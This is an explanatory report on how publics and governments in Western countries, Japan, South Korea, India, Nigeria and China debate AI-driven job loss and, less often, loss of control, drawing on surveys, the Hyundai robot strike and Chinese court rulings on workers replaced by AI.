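In August 2025 YouGov surveyed people in four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five western European ones (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). In all nine, the most common view was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. The share who held this view ranged from 45 to 66 per cent, with Britain and Australia both at 66. The English-speaking countries were more negative than the other five on most questions.

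| Answer | English-speaking countries | Western European countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI's drawbacks will outweigh its benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
| Worried about AI's effect on own future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| The same, among people aged 18–29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

The English-speaking and western European countries do not overlap on any of these questions, but among young adults the least worried English-speaking country was only two points above the most worried western European one. Differences within western Europe can be larger than the gap between the two groups.

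The widest split was over what AI had already done to job security. Britain's net score was −56, meaning far more people thought the effect had been negative than positive. Italy and Spain had slightly positive scores of +6 and +10.

The pattern does not hold for worry about people's current jobs. In each country, between 16 and 27 per cent of workers were worried about AI's effect on their job, and the English-speaking countries were scattered through the ranking. So Britons and Americans differ from western Europeans more in what they expect to happen than in how threatened they feel now.

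Eight months later, King's College London found that 38 per cent of British workers were worried about AI replacing them. Workers may have become more anxious, but the two surveys used different wording and different samples.

The pattern does not hold consistently across the EU either. Ireland is an English-speaking member, and YouGov's five European countries are all in the west. Greece and Lithuania were near opposite ends of the ISSP survey's results on AI job loss, and the Dutch were among the most worried about AI in Gallup's survey.

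Few people in any of the nine countries saw AI as a leading threat to human survival. When asked to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, between 9 and 16 per cent included robots or AI, depending on the country, while between 53 and 65 per cent chose nuclear war. The low figures for AI could leave out people who fear it but fear three other dangers more.

Leaders' positions on loss of control do not simply follow these opinions. Spaniards viewed AI most favourably of the nine publics, with 37 per cent positive and 21 per cent negative, yet their prime minister was among the first to sign the call for control. Britons were among the least favourable, and Burnham issued his own warning two months later.

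## How do the debates run in Japan, South Korea, India and Nigeria?

Politicians in Japan, South Korea, India and Nigeria mostly discuss AI as a technology their countries must not miss out on. Job loss comes up in all four debates, and in South Korea it helped cause a strike at the country's largest carmaker. Loss of control comes up much less, usually at international meetings or in the work of small specialist institutes. Labour shortages, home-grown technology and affordable access get more attention.

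### Japan

Japanese people are less nervous about AI than most. In the 2023 Ipsos survey, 23 per cent of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 52 per cent across 31 countries. Low awareness does not explain this, since more than half of Japanese adults told Pew in 2026 that they had heard or read a lot about AI, according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the results by the Russian news agency APN. But concern may grow, because Japan is one of five countries where APN reports an especially noticeable rise in concern among the young.

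Employers and officials in Japan usually present AI as a remedy for a shortage of workers. The population aged 15 to 64 has shrunk by about 13 million since its peak in 1995, and the Recruit Works Institute estimated in 2023 that the country would be short of 11 million workers by 2040. Employers that can't fill jobs, such as care homes short of night staff, have little reason to see robots as competition for their workers.

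The labour shortage does not protect everyone. The economy ministry projects a surplus of more than two million office workers by 2040, alongside shortages of manual workers and of people who can work with AI. Vacancies for manual work in distant regions do little to help older office workers.

Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, is mainly meant to promote the technology. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Under the law, the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy and can investigate harmful uses, but there are no penalties. The Cabinet Office said the law was needed because Japan was falling behind in AI and many people were anxious about it. It cited a survey in which only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe to use. So people who are not nervous about AI products may still think the rules are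 too weak.

Japan's loudest AI dispute of 2025 was about copyright. In the autumn, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, and users made clips with close likenesses of well-known animated characters. A trade body for publishers and studios demanded that OpenAI stop using its members' work without permission, and Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for AI, called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures". For illustrators, the dispute is also about their livelihoods. Copyright gives them a right to refuse or to demand payment, which they would not have if their only complaint were that a machine was taking work from them.

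Japan has had an AI Safety Institute since February 2024. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted to double its staff quickly and eventually expand it to about 200 people, roughly the size of the British institute. A small network of researchers, the AI Alignment Network, also works on keeping advanced systems under control. But the best-known Japanese voice on superhuman AI is Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, who describes building it as his life's mission.

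### South Korea

South Koreans are more pessimistic than the Japanese about what AI will do to the economy. Pew found that 76 per cent expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. APN reports that 54 per cent expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share in any of the 37 countries surveyed. Yet South Korea is one of the few countries where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI in daily life.

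Only 21 per cent of South Koreans are mainly excited about AI. The share who are mainly concerned must be even smaller, so well over half gave neither answer. Many of them presumably expect AI to be useful to them as customers but bad for them as workers.

In January 2026 South Korea's Hyundai Motor presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and announced that factories would start using it in 2028. Hyundai's shares rose to record highs. Its union wrote to members that the robots would bring "employment shocks" and that none could enter a workplace without the union's agreement (ARY News, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). In *AI robots to bring 'employment shocks,' Hyundai Motor's South Korea union warns* (2026), Yoo describes this as the first clear resistance by a major South Korean union to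 the spread of AI.

President Lee Jae Myung answered a week later. "Once the massive wagon starts rolling, we cannot stop it," he told his aides, and he compared the union's stand to the machine-breaking of the steam age (The Korea Times, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* reports that he also called for a debate on a "basic society", his term for a state that guarantees everyone a decent minimum, because AI could divide rich and poor further.

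The Metal Workers' Union, which represents Hyundai's workers, rejected the comparison with the Luddites. It said the Hyundai branch had only asked for talks under the existing collective agreement, because robots would affect safety, working methods and job security. "Is the role of the state just to let a rolling cart be?" it asked, according to Asia Business Daily.

The union had a point, since asking for negotiations is different from smashing machines. But requiring the union's agreement before any robot enters would give the union a veto, and the president could reasonably object to that.

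Many online commenters supported using robots despite the workers' objections. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a daily newspaper, quotes the demand "Replace everything with robots and lower car prices" and reports that others revived an old insult, "aristocratic union", for well-paid workers with secure jobs. People who comment on news articles are not a representative sample of the public, but their comments show why people who expect job losses may not sympathize with workers who resist them, especially when those workers earn more than most.

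Robots had already taken over some less prestigious work. In April a man named Park, speaking from the union side, told The Korea Times (2026) that people used to push carts of parts by hand, and that the cart was now "a robot quietly rolling across the floor". He said that for warehouse workers, Atlas was the next stage of a change they could already see.

The Hyundai union began partial strikes in July and held its first full-day strike in ten years on 21 August. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) carries a report that describes the July stoppage as the first in the world's car industry over humanoid robots. According to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), the workers also wanted higher bonuses and a later retirement age, and they did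 better on those demands than on the robots.

| Issue | What the union wanted | What the August agreement provides |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI | Job protection, and no robots without its consent | Talks about employment when Hyundai starts new businesses |
| Pay | Higher bonuses | A 4.1% rise in base salary, and bonuses of 400% of monthly base pay plus cash |
| Retirement | A higher age than 60 | A higher age, once parliament changes the law |

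*Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) reports that Hyundai also promised to keep the union informed about new technology and to create 500 technical jobs on its domestic production lines. The published terms do not let the union refuse a robot. In any case, Hyundai will first use Atlas at a plant in the US state of Georgia, far from the union's members in Ulsan.

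The Korea Times (2026) reports that 61.55 per cent of the 31,166 members who voted accepted the deal, so about 12,000 did not. According to the union, Hyundai lost 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales because of the strikes. These workers had enough bargaining power to win a right to talk about robots, but most South Korean employees have far less.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, the day of the union's warning. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending. Like the EU's AI Act, it helps workers who are assessed by software more than those who lose their jobs to it.

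The law also imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no existing model met the criteria. Start-ups complained that the Act was too vague, and civil society groups said it gave too little protection to people harmed by AI, but neither complaint was mainly about loss of control.

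President Lee raised that danger himself, though abroad, when he chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who likens AI to a tiger cub that might one day kill its owner. Lee added that the cub might also grow up to be as lovable as the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*.

At home he talks more about dependence on foreign technology. His government is funding "sovereign AI", systems the country can run without foreign companies. He said critics who think this is a waste when ChatGPT exists might as well say "Let's not farm because there's a lot of rice in Vietnam", according to Financial News (2025). The comparison works if foreign suppliers might one day cut South Korea off. Otherwise, buying from abroad could be cheaper, as it often is with rice.

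### India

Indians use AI eagerly and have quickly become more nervous about it. According to Stanford HAI, the share who were nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by only two. S&P Global found that 77 per cent of the internet users it interviewed used generative AI tools. More than 70 per cent of those aged 18 to 44 feared that AI could eliminate their job, compared with over half of those aged 45 and above.

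However, 89 per cent of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI, the highest share among the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, according to IT-Online. In Europe and the United States, fear of AI often goes with distrust of the people in charge. Indian ministers have more freedom than their counterparts there to promote AI and to promise that they will manage the consequences.

In July 2025, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest information technology company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its workforce. The cuts fell mainly on middle and senior staff. The company's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that AI had made these people unnecessary and blamed a "skill mismatch". Unions called the cuts illegal, protested in several cities and asked the labour ministry to step in.

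Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the cause. TCS had an interest in denying that AI replaces programmers, because clients who believed that could ask why they should keep paying for so many. But the company might have cut the same jobs in any weak year. AI may itself have caused the "skill mismatch", if clients now want AI projects that managers lack the skills for.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called job loss the most feared disruption from AI but said history showed that "work does not disappear due to technology". However, the government's think tank, NITI Aayog, warned in October 2025 that employment in technology services and customer support could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. It said that with the right policies, AI could instead create up to 4 million jobs.

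Modi's historical point may well be right about work in general, but it is less reassuring for India, where office jobs for foreign clients have been one of the few reliable routes into the middle class for graduates. If AI lets an American bank do that work itself, the new jobs could appear in the United States instead of India.

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park. The summits' names show how the agenda changed, from AI "safety" in Britain to "action" in France and "impact" in India. One of India's seven preparatory working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science, economic development and access to computing power. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, which included a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely.

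India made safety one of seven goals. Its national guidelines of November 2025 similarly list loss of control among the risks, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". India also has an AI safety institute, which works through a network of universities. Public money has gone mainly into access. By late 2025 the government was offering researchers and start-ups about 38,000 specialised AI chips for less than a dollar an hour each.

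### Nigeria

Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI of the 15 publics polled by Public First. Zhang and Johnson link such optimism in developing countries to the hope that AI will bring growth and wider access to opportunities. Pew found less enthusiasm, with a quarter of Nigerians mainly excited about AI in daily life, slightly fewer mainly concerned, and about half neither.

Job structure may explain some of the calm. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in rich countries are more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. In Nigeria, about 85 per cent of working people were self-employed in 2024. A trader in Kano who uses a chatbot to write advertisements has no employer who could replace her with it. Stanford HAI found that more than 80 per cent of employees in Nigeria use AI at work regularly or semi-regularly,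 but employees are a small and relatively well-educated minority there, which limits what the finding shows about Nigerian workers as a whole.

Self-employment does not fully protect Nigerians from losing work to AI. Those who write or translate for foreign clients on online platforms compete in the kind of market where earnings fell after ChatGPT appeared. They have no redundancy pay, and nobody will record their lost work as a layoff.

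Nigeria's government presents AI mainly as an opportunity to catch up. The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, commissioned a national AI strategy whose goal is to make the country "a global leader in harnessing the transformative power of AI". The government's main policy on jobs is a training programme meant to give three million Nigerians technical skills.

The greater worry is exclusion. Models trained mostly on English text from rich countries work less well in Hausa or Yoruba, and computing power is expensive where the electricity often fails. In a survey that the UN Development Programme publicised in 2024, only about 5 per cent of Africa's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. The African Union's AI strategy of the same year accordingly concentrates on development, skills, data and infrastructure, though it also covers risks.

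One Nigerian project shows how hard it is to escape dependence on foreign AI companies. In September 2025 the government released N-ATLaS, an open language model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, developed with the Lagos company Awarri. The developers adapted Llama 3, which the American company Meta had made freely available, instead of training a model from scratch. That was a sensible use of a small budget, but Nigeria can repeat it with better models only as long as some foreign company keeps giving them away.

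African researchers disagree about how far this is a safety problem. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues argue that it is. They count dependence on foreign companies, disruption of labour markets and fake videos in elections among the continent's AI safety risks, which is a broader use of "safety" than Bengio's or Burnham's. They also note that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, and propose a joint one. An institute with that agenda would have to divide its time between systems that might escape human control and more ordinary failures, such as systems that misunderstand Hausa.

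### Why is loss of control a minor theme?

There is little evidence that people in these countries dismiss the idea that humans could lose control of AI. All four governments signed the Bletchley declaration, which warns about loss of control. Signing required little of them, but they probably would not have signed if they had thought the danger absurd. The fear was also common in the Public First poll as a whole, which covered Japan, India and Nigeria. But pollsters have mostly not asked people in these countries about it directly, so the public may still dismiss the idea.

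The explanation that other needs come first fits the evidence better, and there is a serious argument for putting them first. The government of a country that develops no leading models can do little to stop one escaping control in California, but it can do a lot to help its own clinics, schools and businesses benefit from AI. An official in Abuja who can fund either a Hausa speech tool for rural nurses or a team to test American models might reasonably choose the speech tool, because the nurses would use it next year and American companies might never give the team access.

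Poorer countries are also harmed when other countries slow AI development. If the United States delayed its most advanced models by 90 days, patients and students elsewhere would also have to wait for them, and their governments would have had no vote on the decision.

But a country with no influence over AI development would still suffer from a catastrophe that began in an American data centre, and a state with few engineers and no spare systems would find it harder to recover. Many small countries can also achieve together what one of them can't, for example by demanding tests before a company may sell to their governments. The disagreement is about whether outside pressure would change what American and Chinese developers do. If it would not, ministers would do better to spend their time on access.

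Dependence and loss of control overlap more than either side usually admits. Suppose a tax authority runs on a foreign model that its own staff can't inspect, correct or replace. From the authority's point of view, it has already lost control, but this isn't loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term, because the company that owns the model can still switch it off. A government that builds its own expertise to reduce such dependence would also be better able to notice when a system misbehaves.

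A lack of local institutions is a good explanation for Nigeria but a weaker one for Japan, South Korea and India, which all have AI safety institutes. The size of an institute may matter more than whether a country has one. Burnham could draw on advice from a large British institute for his warning in November, while Japan's institute had only a few dozen staff when Takaichi promised to enlarge it. South Korea's President Lee quoted a scientist from Toronto when he described the danger to the Security Council.

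Even so, larger institutes alone would probably not change the debate much. South Korea is rich and has an institute, a law with safety duties, and a president who has warned the UN about AI. Yet the AI dispute that stopped its production lines in 2026 was about who decides when a robot may enter a car factory.

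## How is AI job loss debated in China?

Chinese people are among the most positive in the world about AI, yet about half of those who answer online polls expect or fear that it will take their own job. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, cites a 2025 study of 47 countries in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Some researchers doubt that the Chinese figure measures optimism alone, because they think many people take up AI out of fear of what happens to those who don't. A simpler explanation is that technology has made most Chinese people better off and they expect that to continue.

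### Who is worried, and about what?

The most alarming figures come from a survey of 11,814 science and technology workers by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing. *AI in the Workplace* (Zhang, 2025) reports that 85.5 per cent worried about being replaced and 67.6 per cent believed they would lose their jobs to AI within five years. Only about 6 per cent of those worried about being replaced were extremely anxious. *Sink or swim* (2026), in The Straits Times, presents the 85.5 per cent as a forecast rather than a worry, describing them as people who thought they might be unemployed within three years.

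ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes two more surveys, one by the research institute of the internet company Tencent and one by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The table lists them alongside the international polls.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2025 | 11,814 science and technology workers | Worried about being replaced by AI | 86% |
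| Tencent, September 2025 | Over 3,000 internet users | Worried that their professional skills will lose value | Nearly 80% |
| *People's Daily*, 2025 | Young people | Concerned about good jobs and the impact of AI | 72% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Online panel | AI is likely to replace my current job | 52% |
| S&P Global, June 2025 | 1,000 adults with internet access | Afraid that AI could someday eliminate my job | 47% |

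Much of the difference between the survey results probably comes from the wording of the questions. A translator's skills can lose value while she keeps her job at lower pay, so more people should report worry in response to Tencent's question than to S&P Global's. The *People's Daily* question combined AI with "high-quality employment", so a graduate who couldn't find a decent job would have agreed even if AI wasn't the reason. The samples differ too. Programmers, unlike bricklayers, already use AI tools that do part of their work. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 72 per cent of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47 per cent of American workers, so a survey of technology workers is a poor guide to opinion across China.

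The surveys also disagree about age. Tencent found more "occupational anxiety" among younger people, while Zhang found more among older ones, and in the S&P Global poll the oldest group was the most afraid. These findings may be compatible, because young people who have never worked have no job to lose to AI but can still be very anxious about finding one. Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. An internship at an AI start-up that month left Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who had used chatbots throughout her studies, feeling that her skills were close to zero. She asked on social media, "Will I be replaced by AI?"

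Many people in China are both hopeful and worried about AI's effect on jobs. In the Cheung Kong survey, 74.3 per cent believed AI would create new jobs, so at least 59.8 per cent must have both believed this and worried about being replaced. The survey also found that 78.8 per cent thought AI would leave fewer opportunities for the next generation. finews.asia's *China Ranks First for AI Love* reports that in an earlier Ipsos survey, from late 2024, 77 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to create new jobs, the highest share of any country surveyed.

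### The "last bus"

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces this mixture of feelings to the 1990s. Until then, a Chinese state worker depended on the *danwei*, or work unit, for wages, housing, medical care, childcare and a pension. Market reforms exposed state enterprises to competition, and many began losing money. In 1997 the government decided to consolidate strategic enterprises and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse.

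By the end of 1999, over 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs in layoffs known as *xiagang*, literally "stepping down from the post". In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of work. The government opened re-employment centres, paid living allowances and gave tax breaks to businesses that hired the unemployed, but there was too little money and some of it never reached the workers. One local official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers.

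The same reforms were making other people rich. The economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south-east, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. When neighbours' fortunes diverge that fast, people can most easily explain the difference by individual effort. Villagers in the north-eastern province of Liaoning told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on people who had failed to find well-paid work abroad. Officials described the restructuring as inevitable and told people to seize new opportunities. Laid-off workers who believed all this had no reason to resist, because the change would come anyway and failing to adapt would be their own fault.

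Xiang called the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the present chance will be left out for good. Since people can't tell in advance which opportunities will matter, they pursue all of them. Qian's examples include English lessons around 2000, when tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases, and computer science degrees in the late 2010s. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for rudimentary AI courses. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, despite several government warnings about its security.

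If Qian is right, fear can easily look like enthusiasm in polls. Someone who thinks that AI is inevitable and that missing out on it would be ruinous will use it every day and agree that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, just as someone who loves it will. Questions about trust in AI have the same weakness, because a respondent who says she trusts AI may mean that she trusts its answers or only that she expects it to be important.

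Some Chinese workers sound resigned to AI. "Worrying is useless. Replacement is inevitable," a 40-year-old software tester from Nanjing told The Straits Times. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt*, quote his conclusion that "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". A Shanghai lawyer in the same article was not worried at all, and was pleased that a search for precedents now took seconds instead of hours. These views may not be representative, because reporters choose whom to quote and The Straits Times interviewed over 30 people, mostly in the richest cities.

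### Or have people simply gained from technology?

Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told The New York Times that people in China like AI because they find it useful, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. Chinese companies have put AI into the maps, shopping and medical apps that people already use, and most of the leading models are free. The technology writer Afra Wang describes a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying above her apartment. A family with that history probably sees another new technology as good news.

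Another problem with the "last bus" argument is that Indians and Nigerians are optimistic about AI too, though neither country had a *xiagang*. Whatever makes people in fast-growing or poorer economies hopeful about technology could also account for much of Chinese optimism. People can also be optimistic without remembering the layoffs. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at China's two leading universities, nearly all presumably born after the worst of the layoffs, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Qian would reply that parents and schools passed the lesson on. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

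Age differences in the S&P Global survey offer some support for Qian. In China, fear was highest among people aged 55 and over, who were at least 27 when the mass layoffs began. In the United States, fear was lowest in that age group. We would expect this difference if living through *xiagang* had made people more fearful. But older Chinese workers also have a more ordinary reason for fear, because many employers consider even 35 too old.

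The evidence on whether fear of being replaced drives people to use AI is mixed. In the Cheung Kong survey, older and better-educated people used AI more and also worried more about being replaced, which fits this explanation. However, frequent users had fewer mental health problems, when one would expect them to have more if fear drove their use, unless using AI calmed them down. These correlations can't settle the question, but a randomised experiment could provide better evidence. Shen (2025), in *Public Perceptions of AI's Influence on Employment*, registered one in Guangzhou with a planned 800 adults, half of whom would learn how exposed various occupations are to AI. The questionnaire covers job fears and whether people want their children to work for the state. If it also recorded who then signed up for an AI course, the experiment would test the "last bus" explanation, that fear drives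 AI use, fairly directly.

People can also gain from AI as consumers and lose as workers. Chatham House (2024), a London think tank, concluded that AI had not improved the quality of Chinese jobs and that workers reported heavier workloads and more stress. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, 76 per cent of Chinese employees saw gains in efficiency, quality of work and innovation. A designer who finishes twice as many posters a day with AI could agree with both findings, especially if her boss now expects that output.

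Real gains seem enough to explain why most Chinese people approve of AI, but they don't explain why people who expect to lose their jobs pay for courses and queue for software. The "last bus" helps explain that behavior. Qian accepts that much of the enthusiasm is genuine. The weakest part of the argument is still the claim that *xiagang* in particular is the cause, since a bad job market and an employer who demands AI skills would send people to the same courses.

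### What people may not tell a pollster

Censorship can bias Chinese surveys by keeping bad news from people, so that they sincerely hold more positive views. The Star reports, for example, that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. Censorship can also make people hide what they think. More tactful questions might help people answer openly, but they wouldn't correct for the news people never saw.

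Researchers use list experiments to estimate how much people hide their opinions. They randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers then compare this estimate with the share who agree when asked directly.

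*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) found that direct questions in China overstated support for the regime by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that over 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. List experiments give imprecise estimates. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 12 points, compared with about 3 for a direct question put to the same 1,000 people.

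These experiments were about the Party and the political system, not AI, but they indicate how much self-censorship can distort survey answers. To explain the whole gap between Chinese and American views in the 47-country study, self-censorship would have to inflate the Chinese figure by 34 points. That is more than Robinson and Tannenberg found for support of the regime, and saying that a chatbot does more harm than good is surely less dangerous than criticising the Party. Self-censorship may well exaggerate Chinese optimism about AI, but it probably does not account for all of it.

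Admitting fear for one's own job is probably safer than blaming the government's AI policy for that fear or organising other people who share it. The *People's Daily* published its readers' worries about AI and employment, and most of the Cheung Kong respondents admitted theirs. Surveys may therefore measure job anxiety fairly well but provide little evidence of whom people hold responsible.

### Robotaxis and Luddites

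In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against the driverless taxis that Baidu, a Chinese internet company, was running in the city. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* quotes a letter in which the drivers argued that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction". The letter spread widely online but did not stop the driverless taxis. Baidu's service provided about 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, nearly three times as many as the year before.

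Official media were unsympathetic at first. According to ChinaTalk, the state news agency Xinhua compared people who saw self-driving cars as a monstrous threat to a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine. South Korea's president made a similar comparison against Hyundai's union, but the union could answer him in public and then go on strike.

As the complaints continued, ChinaTalk finds, state-affiliated outlets began to treat fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government to manage. In a March 2026 commentary, Xinhua told companies enjoying the "dividends of AI" to protect their workers' employment. By September, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) was listing stronger legal safeguards among the possible reasons for Chinese optimism, along with everyday benefits and familiarity with rapid change.

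### What the courts have decided

Workers have won several well-publicised cases against employers who replaced them with AI. The legal dispute is mostly about a provision of Chinese law that lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one. Employers have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change.

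An arbitration panel in Beijing ruled against a company that had dismissed a worker after automating his job. The man had collected map data by hand since 2009, and his employer switched to automated collection in early 2024 (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The panel held that the switch was a business choice, not an uncontrollable event, so the company could not pass its cost on to the employee (Pak, 2026). The city's labour bureau published the case in December 2025 as one of its ten "typical" disputes of the year.

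The better-known case comes from Hangzhou, a technology hub. A company told a 35-year-old project manager named Zhou that AI could do his work and that his monthly pay would fall from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan. When he refused, the company dismissed him. The court found that the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty and could have continued the contract, according to a statement quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the court also said companies may not unilaterally cut pay or staff because of technological progress. Zhou received 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000.

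In June a Guangzhou court published a similar ruling. A graphic designer named Wei had received 41,000 yuan in severance when AI took over his work. The court ordered his former employer to pay 35,000 more, and the judge wrote that companies should offer such workers retraining or another post before dismissing them.

These rulings make it more expensive for a company to replace people with AI, but do not forbid it. A lawyer quoted in the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) said that replacement does not automatically justify ending a contract. Zhou's compensation equals 10.4 months of his old salary, so a company that no longer needed him would recover it in less than a year, excluding the cost of the software. In Wei's case the extra cost was about $5,200. Costs of this size may persuade an employer to offer retraining when the savings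 from AI are small or uncertain, but not when they are large.

Large layoffs may also be easier to defend than single dismissals if the employer follows the required procedure. The Labour Contract Law lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for dismissing 20 or more people, or a tenth of the workforce, at once. The employer must first try to change the contracts, consult the union or the staff, and report its plan to the labour authorities.

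Enforcement is also weak. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. A lawsuit takes time and money, and a man of Zhou's age may struggle to find another technology job even after he wins. The rulings do not protect people without an employment contract. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in his trade had fallen by more than half, but no employer dismissed him, so he has nobody to sue. He now helps to train an AI model to translate.

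### Official promises on employment

The government wants companies to adopt AI quickly and to keep people in work. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It also calls for assessing the risk to employment and steering innovation towards fields likely to create jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on how to deal with AI's effect on employment. In late May, The Straits Times reported that it was still unclear when the document would be ready.

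Friedman sees a contradiction in a government that aims to dominate AI but objects when companies use it to replace workers. Officials could answer that the pace of replacement matters, and that retraining and reassignment give the labour market time to adjust. China's population is also ageing and shrinking, so automation might eventually fill labour shortages instead of creating unemployment, though that would do little for graduates looking for work in 2026.

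Proposals to share the gains from AI have made less progress. In August 2025 Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said he would favour giving the state a share of what robots produce. Cai Lei, a former vice-president of the online retailer JD.com, has argued against a robot tax because it would take money from companies competing for technological leadership. ChinaTalk considers a universal basic income unlikely, since President Xi Jinping has loudly rejected "welfarism". Yet many gig workers, self-employed people and rural residents fall outside much of the existing welfare system, and the court rulings mostly don't protect them either.

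### What the absence of independent unions changes

All legal unions in China belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, a state body with roughly 300 million members. It must support the Party's drive to adopt AI while representing workers who fear it. Its branches inside companies often work more like personnel departments than unions. Friedman told ChinaTalk that many union officials do their best in an impossible job because they cannot confront management or lead a strike. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the authorities jailed some of those involved.

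Chinese workers usually have to wait until a company has dismissed them and then sue alone, whereas the union at Hyundai could stop production and win talks about robots before they arrived. A worker's victory in court may affect few others, because Chinese courts do not set binding precedents in the way American ones do. A case becomes important when officials select it as a "typical" or "representative" case and state media publicise it. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, says courts and prosecutors are expected to look for cases with educational value. Workers therefore depend on the authorities, who can just as easily keep a case quiet as promote it.

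Hollywood's writers and actors negotiated contracts on AI for their whole industry, but China's short dramas, which are made for mobile phones, have no equivalent. The number of live-action series fell by about 75 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The Straits Times reports that the actress Chen Yuxi cut her fees by a third and still gets offers of only half her old daily wage. Chinese performers have instead relied on public complaints, which state media sometimes amplify, and on courts, which have gradually restricted the copying of faces and voices.

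Chinese people also can't express their concerns through votes on data centres, as Americans have. The state owns urban land and villages own rural land collectively, so a household next to a planned data centre has little power to block it. In Guizhou, a province with many data centres, a student researcher found mostly apathy, and residents told her the buildings had almost no effect on ordinary people.

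This makes the relative quiet about AI job loss in China hard to interpret. Chan and Fu quote a Beijing analyst who sees far less anti-AI sentiment in China than elsewhere, and the surveys suggest she is right. But unions in South Korea and the United States turn workers' private worries into demands that journalists can report and governments have to answer, whereas a Chinese programmer with the same worries is more likely to post a joke about them. One popular target of these jokes was colleague.skill, a program that promises to "distill" co-workers so that they remain useful after AI replaces them.

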